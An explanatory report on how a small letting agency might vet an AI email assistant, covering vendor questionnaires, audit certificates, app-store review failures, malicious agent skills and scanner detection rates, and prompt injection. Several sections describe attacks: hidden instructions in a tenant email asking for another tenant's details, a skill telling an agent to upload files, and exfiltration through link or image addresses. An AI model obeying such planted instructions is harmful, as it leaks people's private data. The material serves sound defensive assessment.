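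Perfect answers can also look suspicious. In *Three Years of Ransomware Susceptibility Index Data Say Your Questionnaire Is Guessing*, Maley (2026) recalls a vendor whose security policy still contained "insert your company name". Maley wrote this for Black Kite, which sells a rival way of assessing vendors, but anyone who opened that policy would have seen the problem.

These are practitioners' impressions, with no counts behind them. A blank answer helps detect a fault only if vendors with the fault leave more blanks than vendors without it, and they may not. A careful three-person company may leave boxes empty because it has no compliance staff, while a large company with a badly designed assistant can employ someone to write good answers. A blank can still prompt a useful question.

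The other main argument for questionnaires is that the buyer can write the answers into the contract. A vendor will probably take more care over a statement it might have to defend in court, and the buyer has a stronger claim if the statement was false. The buyer would have to attach the answers deliberately, because many software contracts include a clause making the signed document the whole agreement.

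Universities rely heavily on contracts, but Kelso and colleagues show that they can do little to enforce them. When a university stops using a product, the best proof it can get that the vendor has deleted its data is the vendor's written statement. Vendors refuse some changes to their terms, and the university then has to accept the risk or go without the product. A firm as small as the letting agency could at least email the vendor its most important question and keep the reply.

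A contract also doesn't reveal faults before the purchase. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) lists what a buyer can't fully verify about a vendor, including how long it keeps data, how well its staff resist being tricked, and how secure its suppliers are. The agency would still have to answer to its tenants for a leak at the vendor or any of its suppliers.

### Certificates in place of answers

Because self-reported answers are hard to trust, many buyers ask for a report from an outside auditor instead. The most common among US software companies is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. The security criteria are required, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report,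 the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. According to EDUCAUSE, most universities will accept a recent Type 2 report as thorough and authoritative.

An auditor's report is better than a vendor's assessment of itself, but the vendor decides which system the auditor examines and can leave out its suppliers. The letting agency's vendor could have a clean report that excludes the model provider, which receives every tenant's email. The office manager can check for this without any training, because the report lists the period and services it covers, the suppliers it leaves out and any tests that failed. It also lists what customers must do, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave.

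ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard specifically for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside body that it has a working management system, including a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, within a scope it sets, so a certified vendor could have an excellent procedure for assessing prompt injection and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in a tenant's email.

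None of SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 or Cyber Essentials (the UK's certificate for basic security) sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public bodies use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a shortcut for judging a vendor's general practices. The public bodies had no comparable certificate for model behaviour, bias or fitness for a particular job, so they relied on the vendor's own answers.

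### Do the answers predict breaches?

Unchecked answers would still be useful if companies that gave good answers had fewer incidents. Insurance offers the best test of this because brokers have the answers and later see the claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a questionnaire about their own security with US claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and cyber risk services, so it has an interest in showing that its questionnaire works.

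For each yes/no question, the company calculated

signal strength = chance of an incident after a "no" ÷ chance of an incident after a "yes".

An incident was either a claim or a report to the insurer of an event that caused no insured loss. A ratio of 1 means the answer was uninformative. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for a question about whether software automatically enforces security settings across the company's systems. Two of the three questions about multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) had ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, so companies that said yes had slightly more incidents. Companies that said yes to all three did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

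A question can have a high ratio and still miss most of the companies that go on to have an incident. If a share n of companies answer no and the signal strength is s, the share of affected companies that had answered no is ns / (ns + 1 − n). The last column below gives this share for four of Marsh McLennan's questions.

| Question | Companies answering no | Signal strength | Affected companies that had answered no |
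|---|---|---|---|
| Software enforces security settings | 4% | 5.58 | 19% |
| Central control of administrator rights on computers | 65% | 2.92 | 84% |
| Fixes for serious flaws within seven days | 76% | 2.19 | 87% |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff every year | 11% | 1.76 | 18% |

A buyer who rejected every company that said no to the strongest question would have avoided only about a fifth of the companies that had an incident. Using the question about fixes instead would have avoided 87% of them, but the buyer would have had to reject three-quarters of all companies. The ratios are correlations, although Marsh McLennan describes them as the effect of each control. A company that enforces its security settings is probably better run in other ways too.

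Companies may also answer more honestly when applying for insurance than when making a sale. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) notes that policyholders can overstate their security to get a lower premium, and works out when an insurer should audit them after a claim. Nobody is likely to audit the answers a vendor gives a letting agency.

Later results were more modest. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reported in August 2025 that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, a ratio of about 1.15. Organisations with phishing-resistant login checks were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker checks. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), which covered the same research, noted that nearly every organisation now has multi-factor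 authentication, so having it distinguishes them less than it used to. Any yes/no question would likewise become less useful for distinguishing vendors once they had all learned to answer yes.

Buyers can also assess a vendor from outside, without its cooperation. *Risky Business* (2019) found that security weaknesses anyone can measure over the internet correlate with botnet infections, in which criminals take control of an organisation's computers. Some companies sell ratings based on such measurements.

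All of this evidence is about ordinary security, such as whether a thief could copy tenants' emails from the vendor's servers. It doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the assistant would follow instructions hidden in one of those emails.

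## What does app-store review stop, and what does it let through?

Unlike a questionnaire, an app-store review has someone other than the vendor look at the product itself. Stores catch many apps that crash, mislead people or ask for data they don't need. They are much worse at catching faults on the vendor's servers and changes made after approval, and most of the important parts of a product built on a foundation model are on a server.

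### What the stores look at

An iPhone developer sends Apple the package that users will install, the listing, a link to a privacy policy, and notes describing any new features. Apple scans the submission, and a person tries the app, using the demo account if it has a login. This usually takes 24 to 48 hours, according to heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*. For updates, Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes software that points human reviewers to suspicious changes. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every Android app it publishes and continues checking after publication.

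If the letting agency's assistant came with a phone app, the app package would mostly contain screens for reading and approving drafts. The standing instructions and the code that looks up tenancy records would be on the vendor's servers, and the model would be on the model provider's. Apple requires the vendor to have its servers running during the review, but only so that the reviewer can use the app. The demo account would presumably contain invented tenants and no hostile emails.

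A vendor can also change an app's assistant after approval, without a new submission, by rewriting its instructions on the vendor's server or switching to another model. Apple forbids apps to download code that changes their features, but neither change requires sending code to the phone. Apple's new rule against apps that change after approval might cover a change that added a feature, but Apple would first have to notice it.

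### Rules for AI apps

Apple's rule on third-party AI, added in November 2025, is the most relevant to the letting agency. Storyboard18's *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (2025) reported that this was the first time Apple's privacy rules had named AI companies. Apple also requires an app's privacy policy to explain how long the developer keeps data and to confirm that any company receiving the data will protect it equally well.

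Other Apple rules cover what the AI produces. A developer who offers a chatbot inside an app is responsible for it, even if its software isn't in the app package. The developer must filter objectionable material and give users a way to report it. In autumn 2026, Apple extended its content moderation rules to cover sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy for Android similarly requires developers to prevent their apps from generating banned material, such as content that exploits children, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. An assistant could have a working report button and produce no offensive text, yet still obey instructions hidden in a tenant's email and send out another tenant's phone number.

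### What review stops

Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected about 2.1 million of them, or 23%. It later approved 387,087 submissions after an initial rejection. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* breaks the rejections down by section of the guidelines, and one rejection can cite several sections:

| Section | Examples of what it covers | Rejections citing it | Share of rejected submissions |
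|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished apps, misleading listings, hidden features | 1,354,418 | 65% |
| Legal | Privacy, intellectual property, gambling | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do very little | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | Payments and subscriptions | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | Offensive content, physical harm, data security | 151,159 | 7% |

Apple reported rejecting more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and more than 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. The data security rule is in the section that reviewers cited least.

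There is also some direct evidence that Apple enforces the third-party AI rule. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app that uses Google's Gemini model quoted a rejection notice requiring the app to explain what data it sent, name the recipient and ask the user's permission first. The developer said that the app already did all this and that they had sent Apple a video to prove it. Another developer quoted almost the same notice in *My App Review Rejection*. The first rejection may have been a mistake, but the notices show that Apple checks for this problem.

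This helps the office manager because an app that has passed review should show a message naming the company that receives the data. The vendor might otherwise be slow to volunteer that name. However, the app requests permission from the staff member holding the phone, not from the tenant whose email it is about to send.

Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from publication on Google Play in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives the 2024 figure as 2.36 million. Google also stopped 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data, down from 1.3 million the year before, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google says its checks on developers now deter bad submissions, but the figures would also fall if its reviewers were missing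 more, and nobody outside Google can tell which it is. Apple's and Google's figures count only what the stores caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

One Apple figure partly shows what gets past the first review. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and that their developers had then altered to commit fraud. Apple attributes such cases to malicious actors, some of them organised, who hide harmful content until an app is approved, and says it keeps improving its tools to catch them. The removals show that Apple keeps checking apps after approval, but also that tens of thousands of apps were dangerous while approved, for a time that Apple doesn't state.

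### An open database behind an approved app

Apple's and Google's app stores both carried Chat & Ask AI, which passes people's questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its maker, Codeway, claims more than 50 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an independent security researcher called Harry had found the app's database open. Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he extracted and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files held complete chat histories, including questions about suicide, and recorded which model each person had used.

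Codeway stored the chats in Firebase, a Google service that gives app developers ready-made storage. By default, Firebase makes it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user, and Codeway's settings gave those users access to the chats. The fault was in Codeway's own copy of the conversations and did not involve the model providers, so a buyer who had checked only OpenAI's security would have missed it.

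Codeway fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). App-store review had missed a fault that was well known, easy to correct and apparently against Apple's rule on data security. A person trying the app would have seen a chatbot that worked properly. heise noted that Apple apparently checks for malware and compliance with its rules, but not the developer's servers.

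Stores could probably check for this fault, since Harry wrote a tool that scans apps for it automatically. Harry found it in 103 of 200 iOS apps, so at least 103 apps with a documented fault were in a store that reviews every app. Malwarebytes doesn't say how Harry chose the 200, so the result doesn't show that half of all iOS apps, or half of all AI apps, leak data.

A much more alarming figure comes from Firehound, a public registry of leaking apps. According to heise, data had been accessible in 196 of the 198 apps listed, and the criteria for choosing apps were unclear. (Malwarebytes attributes Firehound to Harry, and heise to the security firm CovertLabs.) This is not a failure rate, because a registry set up to publish leaking apps would consist almost entirely of them even if only one app in a thousand leaked.

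The office manager could look up an app in Firehound in a minute, and an entry would be a good reason not to buy the app. A missing entry would mean very little, because Harry may never have scanned the app and removes entries once developers confirm a fix.

### A "Featured" extension that began copying chats

Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a web browser, have their own stores. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported on Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool for Chrome with more than 6 million users. It had a rating of 4.7 out of 5 and Google's "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after its staff review an extension.

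On 9 July 2025 the publisher released version 5.5.0, which Chrome installed automatically. This version inserted a script into the page whenever a user opened any of ten targeted AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The script intercepted traffic between the browser and the service, extracted the user's questions and the replies, and sent them to the publisher's servers. It ran even when the user had switched off the VPN, and the only way to stop it was to uninstall the extension. Koi found the same code in three other extensions from the publisher, and counted more than 8 million users across the Chrome and Microsoft Edge stores.

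Koi doesn't say when Google reviewed the extension, so Google may have awarded the badge before the July update. But the badge was still there in December, about five months after the extension started collecting chats. Koi sells a product that detects such extensions, so it benefits from showing that store review fails, although its account of the code is detailed.

In this case, a careful reader of the documents could have caught what the store missed. In the Chrome listing, the developer declared that it was not selling users' data to third parties outside approved uses. But the privacy policy, which The Hacker News reported had changed on 25 June 2025, stated that the company collected AI prompts and replies and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". Anyone who searched the policy for "AI" would have found this two weeks before the extension's update. People who had already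 installed the extension had no reason to look, and Koi says they never saw the new consent message either.

Google did not immediately respond to The Hacker News, and Microsoft said it was investigating. The four extensions were gone from Chrome's store by 18 December and from Edge's by 23 December. Google removed the badges the day before the Chrome versions disappeared, which suggests it acted on the report, but Koi couldn't establish whether Google or the publisher took down the Chrome versions.

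### Labels that disagree with the privacy policy

The contradiction in Urban VPN's documents is common. Google Play asks developers to fill in a Data Safety label, a short summary of what data an app collects and shares. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps. They collected 9,162 apps in August and September 2025 but excluded about a third because they had no usable policy for them.

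Khatun and colleagues used a language model to record whether each policy mentioned collecting or sharing data in each of Google's 14 categories, such as location, messages and financial information, and then compared the results with the labels. The two disagreed in 33.1% of comparisons about collection and 31.1% of those about sharing, usually because the label left out something the policy mentioned. For sharing, the label omitted data that the policy mentioned in 26.0% of comparisons, and the reverse happened in 5.0%. About 70% of apps had a policy that described sharing personal information and a label that didn't.

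More than 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch, but errors by the model could have inflated this figure. Each app was checked on 14 categories for collection alone, so if the model misread just 5% of categories at random, about half of all consistent apps would show a mismatch (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). The model did well but made some mistakes in a check against 100 policies that people had read, with F1 scores of 92% for collection and 91% for sharing. When a policy said only "we may share your information", Khatun and colleagues counted every kind of data the app collected as shared, which would also raise the number of mismatches. They tested other ways of treating such vague wording and still found that labels omitted more about sharing than about collection.

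The study also doesn't show whether an app's label or its policy is accurate. The developer writes both, so they could match and still be false. Some mismatches may arise because developers don't count a company that processes data on their behalf as a third party. The letting agency's vendor could treat its model provider this way, leave the data transfer off the label and believe it had filled in the form correctly.

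The office manager can compare the label with the policy in perhaps ten minutes and might find a good question to ask the vendor. But mismatches are so common that finding one is little evidence that this vendor is worse than its competitors.

### Stores for chatbots and agent skills

AI products also come from newer stores that have much less experience reviewing apps. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, examined 786,036 custom chatbots and similar apps from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They found 15,146 (about 1.9%) with misleading descriptions, 1,366 that collected sensitive personal information contrary to their own privacy policies, and 15,996 that generated harmful content, such as hate speech. These figures are more than two years old.

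Recent research has concentrated on agent skills. A skill is a folder whose main file tells an AI agent, in plain language, how to do a particular job, and it may include scripts for the agent to run. The user copies in the folder, and the agent follows the instructions with whatever access it already has. If the letting agency used a general AI agent to run its mailbox, it might install a skill for chasing late rent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

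Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or 0.16%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that 82 of 134,934 concealed a harmful purpose. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues judged 5.4% of 6,309 listings malicious or suspicious, but about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools published as such. Even specialists who can read every line disagree about individual cases. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 confirmed skills and agreed that 95 were malicious.

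Yang and colleagues measured what the stores' scanners catch, and their results are the closest estimate of a true detection rate for any store. They assembled 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills and ran six scanners on them. The table shows five of the scanners, each with the language model that gave it the best overall score, though the stores may run them with other models.

| Scanner | Store that uses it | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
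|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules (no language model) | ClawHub | 7.4% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | ClawHub | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skillspector, from NVIDIA | ClawHub, SkillMD | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner, from Cisco | SkillMD | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter, a community tool | None | 93.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's own rules look for known patterns, and they missed most attacks because no rule matched or because the attack was written in ordinary sentences. Scanners that use a language model caught far more, so automated review can work much better than ClawHub's rules suggest. The scanners' mistakes were often errors of judgement. Some detected the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block. Many false alarms came from skills that handled passwords or keys for legitimate reasons, such as a phone-call service that sent its own key back to the company that issued it.

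False alarms matter a great deal when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, roughly the rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. skill-scanner would catch about 152 of them but also flag about 17,800 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. A non-expert who sees that warning on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

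Malicious skills do get past the checks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports finding 262 previously undisclosed ones in three stores that run or claim to run security checks, including ClawHub. The researchers told the stores about them and were still waiting for confirmation. It can also be hard to tell whether a store checks skills at all. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, another large store, but Pandey and colleagues say its documentation describes automated scans at installation.

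A skill can also be risky without being malicious. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, half the listings showed evidence that the skill could run commands on the user's computer, and 13% that it could access passwords or similar credentials. 1,306 listings had a harmless verdict but high or critical exposure, meaning they could do a lot of damage if something went wrong. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen listings with harmless verdicts in full and found no missed attack, so these verdicts seem sound about attacks. But they don't cover what an agent could do with a tenant's records if the skill had a mistake in it.

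Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings that Pandey and colleagues could check did so, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. In at least one major agent, the list only determines which tools the agent may use without asking the user first, and doesn't block the others. An office manager therefore can't rely on the listing to learn what a skill could access, and would do better to restrict what the agent itself can open.

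## Can a review on paper detect exposure to prompt injection?

A review on paper can establish how much harm a successful attack on the letting agency's assistant could do, but not whether an attack would succeed. The office manager could work out the potential harm from an ordinary description of the product, but none of the four forms leads the reviewer to it, and asking the vendor whether the product is protected doesn't help much.

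### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the tenancy record and the tenant's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and writes its reply by predicting one token after another. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions.

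Vendors can mark the email as data, and model providers train their models to give the vendor's instructions priority. Both measures help, but the marks are only more text in the same input. The training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but it still can.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers fixed that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

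In direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the product, as a visitor to a chatbot on the agency's website could. In indirect injection, an attacker without access to the product leaves the instructions in an email, web page or file that the product will read. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve it. The mailbox assistant is mostly exposed to indirect injection, because it reads messages from anyone who knows the agency's address.

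Suppose an attacker writes from a free email account, posing as a tenant with a broken boiler. Lower in the email, perhaps in white text on a white background, the attacker asks the assistant for another tenant's contact details. If the model acts on this request, it tells the vendor's software to look up the other tenancy, just as it would if the office manager had asked. The software runs the lookup because the assistant has permission to open every record. The model then writes a reply that includes the phone number and, with automatic sending switched on, the software emails it to the attacker.

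The attacker doesn't need a password. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that the attacker can trick into using permissions the attacker lacks.

### What the four forms contain

Only the Texas Bar form has a question that names prompt injection, and a tool can still fall in the low-risk band if the answer is "no". The ICO's template includes a question about security flaws in general. A manager who had never heard of prompt injection could easily take that question to be about passwords and past breaches, though they would soon read about prompt injection if they searched the web for security flaws in AI email assistants.

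The DPIA and the FactSheet do collect the relevant facts, though. A reviewer could learn from them that the assistant reads emails from the public, opens tenancy records and sends replies, and still not notice that this combination creates a prompt injection risk.

### "Are you protected against prompt injection?"

A buyer whose questionnaire asks whether a product is protected against prompt injection will probably get a yes, and the vendor may well believe it. The vendor may have told the model in its standing instructions to ignore requests in emails, bought a filter, or relied on the model provider's training. It may also have misunderstood the question. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says that many people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its own rules. He says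 that developers who make this mistake often decide the problem isn't theirs. Such a vendor might answer yes because its model refuses to write anything offensive.

A vendor can have good reason to say its product is protected against prompt injection and still be wrong. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take an organisation's data by sending it a single email. Microsoft had a filter to detect injection attempts and another safeguard that removed links, but the attack got past both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365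 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. If a customer had asked in January 2025 whether Copilot was protected against prompt injection, Microsoft could reasonably have said yes.

Test results can mislead in the same way. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises work by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. After the researchers repeatedly revised their attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A vendor that had bought one of these defences could have quoted the original figure in good faith.

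### One attempt and a hundred

Companies that sell filters often advertise that they catch "95% of attacks" or similar, which Willison calls a failing grade in security. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

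A public competition gives some realistic values for q. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To count, an attack had to make the model do something harmful and conceal it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
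|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the most resistant model in the competition) | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% (a filter that catches 95%, if everything it misses works) | 40% | 99% |
| 8.5% (the least resistant model in the competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same email 100 times would probably work less often than the table suggests, and a vendor that notices the failures can block the sender. But attackers who learn from each failure do better than it suggests. The contestants could see the whole conversation, whereas someone emailing the letting agency would see only the reply. An attacker could partly make up for this by buying the same assistant, practising on it in private and then sending the agency one email.

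### Repeated attempts on current models

Even recent models are much more vulnerable to revised attacks than to known ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that browse the web against injections collected from live websites. The unchanged injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When software revised each injection after every failure, for up to 64 tries, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. A vendor that tested its product only with known attacks could therefore truthfully report blocking at least 96% of them.

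Chen and colleagues also tested models as injection detectors. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean web pages. At that rate, an agency that received 300 harmless emails a week would get more than 40 false warnings. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection when doing a task.

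The strongest recent model resisted injection much better than the others tested, though not perfectly. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents attack seven models in 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks for a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking confirmation tries to make the assistant record health readings as well. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts, and in 66% after the full budget of up to 320. The other six models resisted in only 1% to 34% of scenarios after 150 attempts.

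Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off Google's usual safeguards for its Gemini models, so a finished product should do better. In a separate test with the safeguards on, their attack still succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

The planted goals were also harmless, so a model got no credit for refusing to do obvious damage. This makes the results more relevant to the letting agency, because looking up a phone number and putting it in an email is what its assistant is for and doesn't look dangerous.

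These results depended heavily on the attacker, and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon itself. Three models that anyone can download succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios, but against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 85% to 91%. The letting agency's risk depends a good deal on which model the vendor pays for, and the vendor of a cheap assistant has a reason to choose a cheap model.

The office manager should therefore ask which model the assistant uses, but it is hard to tell from the name how well it resists injection. The best models are becoming more resistant. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano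 in 8.4%.

Checking a product's output may work better than relying on the model to resist injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports campaigns of 500 rounds of direct injection, aimed at making models disclose information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. With a filter on the output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would be harder to build for the letting agency, because its assistant sometimes has to send out phone numbers and the filter would have to check who is entitled to each one.

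### Three questions an office manager can answer

A reviewer can instead assume that an injection will eventually succeed and ask what the attacker would gain. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. The theft requires all three, so removing any one of them prevents it.

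Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes text from people the owner has no reason to trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, Meta requires a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check. Meta's version is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things, so it also covers an attacker who wants to delete the agency's emails rather than read them.

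The office manager can turn these properties into three questions. Does the product read text from strangers? Can it reach private data? Can it send or change anything outside itself? The answers should be on the vendor's website or in the product's settings, and they don't depend on how good the vendor's defences are.

| How the agency sets up the assistant | Text from strangers | Private data | Sends or changes things | Result under Meta's rule |
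|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the mailbox, looks up records, sends replies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not allowed |
| The same, but staff approve every reply | Yes | Yes | Only with approval | Allowed, as long as staff read the drafts |
| Answers general questions on the website, with no access to the mailbox or records | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Writes to landlords from the tenancy records and reads no incoming mail | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed, unless staff paste tenants' emails into the records |

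Meta's worked example is an email assistant much like the letting agency's. One remedy Meta suggests is to let the assistant process messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The agency can't do that, because it most needs to answer tenants, and it has no reason to trust one tenant with another's phone number.

David C passes on a principle that suits the agency better. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while the assistant reads a tenant's message, it could open only that tenant's record and reply only to the address on file. An injected request for someone else's details would fail because the vendor's software would refuse the lookup whatever the model wrote. The office manager could ask the vendor, "When the assistant is reading one tenant's email, can it open another tenant's record?" A vendor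 that has thought about injection should be able to answer quickly, and the answer is much harder to fudge than a general yes.

An assistant with this safeguard would still get three yeses, so the questions produce false alarms. They would flag almost every mailbox assistant that is useful enough to buy. If they flag safe and unsafe products equally often, they can't help the agency choose between vendors. They are useful for showing which settings to change. An agency that gets three yeses can still buy the product and switch off automatic sending or connect fewer records.

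### Cases the three questions get wrong

The questions can also miss an exposed product. An assistant might answer staff questions from the mailbox and the records but be unable to send anything. An office manager would reasonably answer no to the question about sending, and the product would pass. But if the assistant can display links, an injection can make it put private data inside a link's address, and the data goes to the attacker's server when someone on staff clicks the link. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of this attack. If the software loads images from outside addresses, an image's address can carry data out in the same way, without a click.

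A non-expert who assessed Copilot in early 2025 from its description as a tool that answers questions and drafts text would probably have answered yes to only two of the questions and missed the flaw. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by asking more specifically whether the assistant can show links or images that lead outside the company. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking those links and images, so a vendor should know whether it has done so.

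Human approval satisfies Meta's rule, but Meta warns that people may confirm things blindly. A staff member who approves 80 drafts a day will probably spot another tenant's phone number in a message about a boiler, at least at first. A change to one digit of the agency's bank details would be much harder to spot. Approving outgoing emails also doesn't protect against links on the screen or changes the assistant can make to records without approval.

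Removing private data doesn't make a product safe either. Meta's diagram originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things could do harm without private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of Meta's security researchers replied that, under the rule, access to any sensitive system counts the same as access to private data. On that reading, the agency's mailbox is sensitive even if it contains no secrets, because emails from it carry the agency's name.

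The answers can also become outdated if the vendor adds a connector, a link to another service such as a calendar or a payment system. An assistant that could only draft replies in March might be able to send money in June. Staff can cause the same problem by combining tools themselves, and Willison warns that vendors can't protect users who do this.

Willison and Meta both justify their rules by explaining how attacks work, and neither reports a trial with ordinary buyers. The questions are short and concrete, which should help, but it is unknown how often an office manager would answer them correctly.

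### How often it happens

Researchers find these flaws regularly. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The same month, the security vendor Rein Security announced that it had found a five-stage chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass security controls, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Security vendors benefit from publicising such findings, but a buyer would be very unlikely to discover such a chain by reading documents.

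Known attacks by criminals are much rarer. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for applications built on language models. But Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that, according to OWASP, injection wouldn't make the top ten on incident counts alone. Cyber Security News reported that OWASP weighted practitioners' votes at about 75% and its data on 7,714 incidents at about 25%. The first-place ranking therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns.

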